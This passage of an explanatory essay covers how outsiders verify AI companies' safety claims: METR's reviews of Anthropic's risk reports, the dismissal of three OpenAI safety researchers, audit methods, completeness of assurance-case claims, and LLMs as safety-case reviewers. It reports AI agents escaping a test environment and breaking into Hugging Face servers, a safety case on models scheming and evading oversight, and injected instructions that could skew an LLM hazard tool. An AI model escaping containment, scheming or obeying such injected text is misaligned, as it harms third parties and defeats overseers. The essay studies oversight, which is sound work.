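### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the most to check such reports from outside. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read an unredacted draft, received written answers and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report identifies.

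METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method.

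Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

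The reviewers therefore accepted the top claim but not much of the argument for it. The justification matters because sound safeguards may still support the claim for the next model, whereas limited capabilities support it less with every improvement. Someone who read only the public report would also have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered the mistake.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself. METR had much more access this time, including extensive non-public data. In the review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in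 a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers. This is a respectable reason, since evidence of how a company speeds up its research could well help its rivals do the same, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that an outsider would need to judge the claim.

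METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the public argument has gaps. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

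### Can staff raise safety concerns?

Many frameworks and codes include the claim that employees can object to unsafe decisions without suffering for it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, is a useful case for working out what evidence that claim needs.

In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a report in late August. The dismissed researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. (Korbak is also one of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper on safety cases with Hilton.)

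*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

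The three fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they write that communications about the dismissals "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

The public facts don't show whether the company punishes dissent. It may have dismissed the three people for their criticism and called it a breach of trust, or it may welcome dissent and have had to dismiss them for leaking secrets. An auditor with access to the files could look for evidence of which explanation is right.

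| Question | Evidence for OpenAI's account | Evidence for the researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule clear? | A written policy, older than the messages, covers what staff may tell evaluators | The policy was vague, or managers had encouraged staff to speak freely to METR |
| What did the researchers share? | Secrets that METR had no permission to see | Material that METR needed for its task, without sensitive details |
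| How did the company treat similar cases? | People who leaked as much, but had never criticised the company, also lost their jobs | They received a warning |
| Who made the decision? | Investigators with no stake in the matter | Managers whom the three had criticised |

OpenAI has not explained the violation in detail. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of the people concerned, but without the details nobody outside the company can judge which account is right.

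Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees may believe the other one and be afraid to speak up. The company's claim about speaking up could then be false even though it had behaved fairly. Relevant evidence would include anonymous surveys from before and after the dismissals, and the number of safety objections that staff record. Chance would be unlikely to explain a fall from 40 objections in one quarter to 22 in the next, but a quieter release schedule might. An auditor could also pick a recent launch, ask the engineers privately what had worried them about it, and check how many of those worries anyone had put in writing.

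California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. If a company wants its staff to be candid with evaluators, it needs a written rule about what they may share, preferably one that the evaluator has also seen.

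### Audits, interviews, records and whistleblowers

Well before these reviews, Brundage and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that statements of principle were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether companies acted on them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", for which people could produce evidence and arguments. Their proposals included third-party audits, red teams, payments to people who find safety problems, shared records of incidents, and audit trails that document how developers built a system.

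No single method is enough for claims about an organisation, because each misses something that another can find.

| Method | What it is good at showing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of procedures | Whether staff follow the company's own rules | Whether the rules reduce risk |
| Interviews | Whether people understand and trust the rules | Things that people are afraid to say, or that nobody thinks to ask about |
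| Access to records | What people did, and in what order | Conversations and doubts that nobody wrote down |
| Whistleblower protection | Problems that managers hide | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report |

The methods also support each other. A whistleblower can tell an auditor which records to request, and the records can show whether the whistleblower is right. But a lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If better protection raises each person's chance of reporting to 20%, that probability falls to about 11%.

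Proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more continuous access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January by Brundage and others, sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. This would meet part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, since the evaluators would see a model's development as it happened. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place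 inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did.

The arrangement began on 15 October. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This differs from the terms METR had accepted earlier for its first review of the August report, and from the 2025 frameworks, none of which promised evaluators this freedom.

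*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is still not a sufficient check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

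Gyges is too dismissive about independence, because METR later published conclusions, in October and November, that were unwelcome to Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them. If METR's staff found that Anthropic was about to deploy a model it could not control, they could warn the public in general terms but could not order the company to stop.

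## Can a set of such claims be complete?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can check the claims the company makes about itself, but will find it harder to tell whether the company has made all the claims it needs.

A claim set can be incomplete in two ways. It lacks sufficiency if all its members could be true while the claim above them is false. It lacks coverage if it leaves out a relevant hazard, life-cycle stage or responsible party. Suppose the hospital's top claim is that no patient with a collapsed lung waits more than an hour because of the X-ray model, and that it rests on five claims:

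- The developer set a limit on how many collapsed lungs the model may miss.
- The developer checked who had labelled the training images.
- An independent laboratory tested the model on 400 images.
- The hospital trained its radiologists to use the ranking.
- Hospital staff compare the ranking with the radiologists' reports every week.

The five claims address every stage from requirements to operation, and the developer, the laboratory and the hospital, so the set seems to have coverage, but it is not sufficient. All five could be true of a model that misses half the collapsed lungs, because the set includes no claim that the model passed the test or that staff act on the comparisons.

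An alternative to the five claims is a single claim that a radiologist reads every image within ten minutes of its arrival. If that is true, the model cannot make anyone wait an hour, so the claim is sufficient. It has almost no coverage, because it leaves out the developer, the testing and the updates. On a night when one radiologist covers two departments, the claim is false and nothing else supports the top claim. The five claims are still more likely to mislead a reviewer, because a case with a claim in every category looks complete.

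A set can also become incomplete without any of its claims becoming false. Suppose the hospital hires an outside company to read its images at night. The hospital's own radiologists still have their training, and staff still make the weekly comparison. But the night readers have never heard of the ranking, and the case contains no claim about them. A rule that reopens the case only for new versions of the model would not reopen it here, because nobody has changed the model.

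### The claim that nothing is missing

An author can make a breakdown logically sufficient by adding a side-claim that the parts cover the whole. For example, if the model can delay a reading in only three ways, and the hospital has prevented all three, then the model will not delay a reading. Without the claim that there are only three ways, the conclusion would not follow, because there could be a fourth.

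The side-claim does not remove the doubt, but it shows the critic where to look. The hospital now has to defend the statement that its analysts know every credible way the model could cause a delay, rather than a vague impression that its case is thorough. A critic can refute that statement by finding one that they missed. The fact that the analysts know of no other way is weak support for the statement unless somebody has looked for one.

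Authors can sometimes choose parts that are exhaustive by definition. For example, a patient's wait consists of the time before the image enters the queue, the time in the queue, and the time from the reading until a doctor hears the result. The hospital still has to show that each period is short, so it needs to know which hazards could lengthen it. The division helps because narrow questions make gaps easier to notice. An analyst who thinks only about the model may never consider that nobody might answer the phone in the emergency department.

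### Three schemes for full coverage

Several researchers have tried to make gaps less likely by giving the writers of assurance cases a standard set of parts. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply six factors from quality control in manufacturing to each stage of a product's life. Five of the fifteen stages cover requirements, six cover testing and four cover the period after deployment, and they are mostly taken from international standards. The factors are people, machines, methods, materials (including data and documents), environment (including the organisation's policies) and measurement. Measurement is a check on each of the other five, so every stage has ten parts and the whole case has at least 150.

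Chen and colleagues say this framework ensures "exhaustive coverage" of safety arguments. They illustrate it with three parts of a case for a self-driving system from the company Wayve, in which a single neural network does all the driving. They do not test the coverage, for example by checking whether the grid would have led anyone to the causes of past accidents.

The grid has some visible omissions. It has no separate phase for building the component, which Chen and colleagues include under requirements. Engineers train the network when they build a learned system, yet none of the five requirements stages is about training. The grid also has no stage for retiring the vehicle. It doesn't separate the parties either, so a company that runs a fleet of the cars would have to work out which parts it is responsible for.

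The larger problem is that the grid sorts activities, not the ways someone could get hurt. A team could fill in all 150 parts without thinking of a pedestrian who pushes a wheelchair backwards across a junction. The argument that the requirements include that pedestrian rests on a claim that they are "complete and correct", and the evidence for this claim is a review report. The exhaustiveness side-claim therefore remains, and its support depends on what the reviewers happened to know.

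Filling in so many boxes may also become mechanical. In the published worksheet on staff, the row for running the tests contains a claim about the people who set up the test environment, apparently copied from the row above.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, start from hazards instead. Their "4+1" principles are roughly these:

1. The safety requirements address the software's contribution to the system's hazards.
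2. Engineers preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

The "+1" is that confidence in the other four should be in proportion to the software's contribution to the risk.

These principles would catch an omission that the grid allows, since an author has to connect every requirement to a hazard. But the first principle takes the system's hazards as given, so a hazard that the engineers overlooked produces no requirement. The principles are also about software, so the night readers would fall outside them, along with most of what happens after release. Claims about an organisation come in mainly through the "+1", as reasons for confidence. The second principle is hard to apply to a learned model below the level of measurable requirements, because the model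 has no readable design in which engineers could trace the intent.

The Overarching Properties are the most compact scheme. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, presents them as a possible alternative to long lists of objectives in aviation. There are three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
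- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Whether these properties are complete depends largely on the words "desired" and "foreseeable". They seem to cover everything, because they deal with what people wanted, what they built, and anything they built without needing it. But if the people who define the desired behaviour of the X-ray model never speak to the night staff, all three properties could hold while the night staff suffer the consequences. Correctness also doesn't cover conditions that nobody could foresee. The properties describe a product, so the organisation matters only as a source of evidence about it.

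Innocuity is especially difficult to show for neural networks. In ordinary code, an engineer can point to a function that no requirement calls for. But a medical imaging model might learn to judge how ill a patient is partly from the lettering that portable machines print in the corner of an image. No separate part of the network does this, so nobody can isolate this behaviour and assess its impact.

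All three schemes can miss staff using the ranking for something else, such as deciding which emergency patients can go home. Someone would have to include this use in the grid's monitoring plan, the principles' list of hazards or the properties' definition of desired behaviour. The schemes are still worth using together because they divide the case in different ways. A team that has worked through the 4+1 principles and then turns to the grid will at least notice that it has no claims about the people who handle incidents.

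### Arguing by removing doubts

Another approach is to look for reasons why the case might be wrong. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes one such method. For each claim, the case's writer lists the ways in which the claim could be false, the evidence unreliable or the reasoning invalid, then tries to eliminate these "defeaters" one by one. Confidence in the claim depends on how many of the known defeaters the writer has eliminated, for example three out of five.

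This changes what an author spends time on, since another favourable test adds nothing unless it removes a doubt. But the count means little without a record of how thoroughly the team searched for defeaters, because a team can get a better score by searching less. A team that thought of only three defeaters and eliminated them all has a perfect score, while a team that eliminated 17 out of 20 does not, although it probably understands its system better.

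Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument and adds a search for defeaters. Whoever writes the case has to refute each defeater, change the case or the system to deal with it, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

The standard concerns only information that would change the decision, so it is less demanding than it sounds. Learning that the hospital's test set had 398 images instead of 400, for example, would not change the decision. But nobody can inspect information that does not exist yet, and people disagree about what is credible. In practice, an author can show only that capable people looked for something that would change the decision and found nothing.

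How they recorded their attempts therefore matters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Its template has fields for who raised the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. In one example, the claim is that a drone can safely fly in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

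The same template works for the hospital's claim about weekly comparisons. A reviewer might object that the comparisons cannot reveal a collapsed lung that both the model and the radiologist missed, and that radiologists may look less carefully at images the model has placed last. This objection is an undercutting defeater because, even if all the comparisons took place, a short list of misses no longer shows that there were few misses.

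The hospital first asks a second radiologist, who cannot see the ranking, to reread 300 low-ranked images chosen at random. The radiologist finds no missed cases, but the doubt remains, because even if 1% of low-ranked images contained one, a sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing none. In a department with 1,000 low-ranked images a week, 1% would be ten missed cases, as many as the hospital normally finds in a week. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 images.

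The safety officer then works backwards from the 260 people the hospital diagnosed with a collapsed lung in the past six months. The officer looks up any earlier images of them and finds two that showed the collapse but that the model had ranked low and the radiologist had misread. The hospital can accept two such misses in six months. The officer still cannot count the patients who recovered without treatment or went to another hospital, so some doubt remains, though less than before. The finished card might look like this.

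| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The weekly comparison cannot reveal cases that the radiologist also missed |
| Who raised it | A radiologist from another hospital, during a review |
| When | Version 3.1, after six months of use |
| Where | The claim about weekly comparisons, for low-ranked images |
| Why it matters | The log of misses could stay short while the model gets worse |
| How the hospital responded | Each month, staff check earlier images of every newly diagnosed patient |
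| Residual doubt | Patients who recovered untreated or went elsewhere |
| Who accepted it | The medical director, until 1 June |
| Reopen if | Staff find two or more such cases in one month, or the model changes |

At the observed rate, we would expect two cases in a month by chance about once every two years, so the trigger should cause few false alarms. The entry on who accepted the doubt may be the most useful, because later readers can ask that person about it.

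### How good are people and language models at finding gaps?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team led by Stephen Barrett, describes a careful search for flaws in a safety case by Google DeepMind. The case argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and built counter-arguments.

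Many of the gaps concerned the case's scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or specified whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case included harm from mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was itself scheming. The reviewers also found missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters.

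Their most interesting objection was to the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. This was part of DeepMind's support for the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could also evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody had needed to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

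CrowdStrike is a strong counter-example, since losses in the UK alone reached an estimated $2 billion. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. A loosely defined scope would matter less if it was research. The reviewers found useful objections in four person-months, but there is no way to tell from the review how many others they missed.

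Language models could make such searches much less work. An early attempt was CoDefeater, by Hunter and Cohen (2024) with two colleagues, which used a language model to suggest defeaters because finding them depends heavily on experts' judgement and creativity. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such methods promising, but notes that their coverage is limited and that people must still judge the results.

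People do not judge the results consistently, though. In another experiment from 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers graded how well each defeater identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the grades using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

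The lowest value exaggerates the disagreement. In the cruise control case, the two reviewers gave the same grade to the explanations for 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave most explanations the top grade, so they would have been expected to agree on 57% by chance. But even perfect agreement would have shown only that the defeaters were specific and reasonable, not that they identified real gaps.

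Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a classifier to do the grading. They report that it agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. However, they tested it mainly on defeaters they had selected because the reviewers disagreed, so almost any third set of grades would have compared well.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used language models to do the whole review. Four models reviewed four small published cases on four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five runs each, for a total of 960 reviews. Some of the findings were good. For example, DeepSeek-R1 identified that a case for an infusion pump contained a claim that overdoses had been dealt with but nothing to support it. In other reviews, models referred to parts of a case that did not exist, or failed to list all the duplicate labels in a case that contained several. The models'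 ratings agreed less than chance would predict in nine of the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so these mistakes are a poor guide to what a model would miss today. Yu and colleagues also had no list of the true faults in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found, a problem that better models do not solve. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was.

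In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found similar weaknesses across the field. They surveyed 14 works, 8 of which tested effectiveness. In one of these 8, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had fully identified more than half of all the defeaters. Graydon and Lehman object that the model may have seen the published examples in training, and that small academic cases don't represent real ones well. They conclude that nobody had yet shown that the approach works. They also ask whether a checklist of common defeaters would help human reviewers just as much, which would be easy to test.

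The clearest numbers come from a neighbouring field, the peer review of research papers. In *PRISM* (2026), the best automated reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws and human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that the automated reviewer raised were invalid. Part of its advantage may come from comparing it with one person at a time. If three people each found 31% of the flaws independently, together they would find about 67%. They would probably find fewer, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. The percentages are also based only on flaws that reviewers had identified, so they exclude any flaw that every reviewer missed.

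A method ecologists use to count fish can also estimate how many such defeaters remain undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defeaters in the hospital's case and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters. If that reviewer also found half of all the defeaters, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimate would be 100 defeaters, of which 68 remain. Reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, a hospital with an estimate of 68 remaining defeaters would know to continue the review.

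### Why nobody can prove that a case is complete

Reviewers can find gaps in a set of claims, but they cannot show that they have found them all, because some hazards are unknown to everyone. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains why unknown hazards are unavoidable for automated vehicles, which operate in an "open context", an environment that engineers cannot fully specify in advance. Gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests. Careful development can reduce the resulting risk but not eliminate it.

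Even a list that contained every hazard at release goes out of date when people find new uses for the system or when the work around it changes, as it did with the night readers.

The third difficulty is a regress, which is particularly awkward for claims about organisations. The hospital's case is complete only if its analysts found every credible hazard. To support this, the hospital claims that the analysts were competent and had enough time. To support that, it claims that managers would have noticed if the analysts had lacked competence or time. The hospital makes all these claims about itself, so if it is badly run, it may be wrong about all of them.

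An outside reviewer helps but does not end the regress, since somebody has to vouch for the reviewer. The Nimrod inquiry blamed the independent adviser, among others. Automating the search does not end the regress either. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard-analysis tool based on a language model to the tool itself. The hazards it lists include that instructions hidden in a system's description could make the tool leave out or downgrade hazards, and that links between its findings could break, leaving reviewers unable to detect gaps in coverage. These warnings are sensible, but a tool that misses a type of hazard in other systems is likely to miss it in itself too.

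This argument does not apply when a problem is small enough for people to check every possibility. For example, a claim that the rule for leaving children's X-rays in order of arrival handles every possible age can be complete. However, the side-claim that only age matters is again open to doubt.

The regress also doesn't make such claims untrustworthy. Measuring instruments have to be checked with other instruments, and people still weigh things successfully. A chain of claims becomes more trustworthy when it reaches evidence that the organisation did not produce and could not easily influence. For instance, an outside examiner could remove 20 known hazards from a copy of the hazard list and count how many a fresh team of analysts finds. If the team finds 18, the hospital has evidence about its search that doesn't depend on its opinion of its own staff. The result is still only weak evidence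 about how well the search finds hazards that the examiner could not imagine.

### What an organisation can show instead

A hospital can replace the claim that its case is complete with a more modest one that it can support properly. The new claim might read: "The case deals with all 42 hazards in version 6 of our hazard list. We compiled the list using the search described in the attached record. We will reopen the case by 1 June, or sooner if any of the listed events occurs."

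The first sentence describes completeness relative to a stated list. Anyone can check it by going through the 42 hazards. But a short list is easy to complete, so the reader needs to know where the list came from and to compare it with others, such as a regulator's reports of incidents with similar products. It also helps if authors state what a list is not for, as the NCSC does with its machine-learning principles.

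The record of the search should show who searched, for how long, with what methods and with what result. Gohar and colleagues propose keeping rejected defeaters as well as accepted ones, with the reasons, so that a later reviewer can see whether a rejection still makes sense. Loba and colleagues propose putting the methods for dealing with uncertainty in a separate "soundness argument" within the case. They define an argument as sound if experts judge that the remaining uncertainty is small enough, so the conclusion still depends on judgement, but other experts can examine that judgement.

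Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add the decision-maker. They worry that people under time pressure, using documents that an AI system wrote, may approve a case that nobody really understands. They propose that the decision-maker write down what they do not understand about the system, the case and the decision, and whether it matters. They tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write safety-critical code. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker can explain, predict and challenge the case, but nobody has taken the tests yet. A decision-maker could easily fill such a record with harmless admissions, so it would work best if someone else asked the questions.

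The reopening rule covers changes that could invalidate the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommended adding an explanation of what observed behaviour would make it invalid, because the case relies on the absence of certain abilities, some of which developers are deliberately improving. For the hospital, the listed events might include a new version of the model, a new type of scanner, a missed case above the limit, and any change in who reads the images. For each event, there needs to be someone who would hear about it. The contract with the night readers probably went through the purchasing department, where nobody would know that signing it should reopen a safety case.

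No list of events can include changes that nobody foresaw. A fixed expiry date is crude, but it forces a review even if nothing on the list has triggered one.
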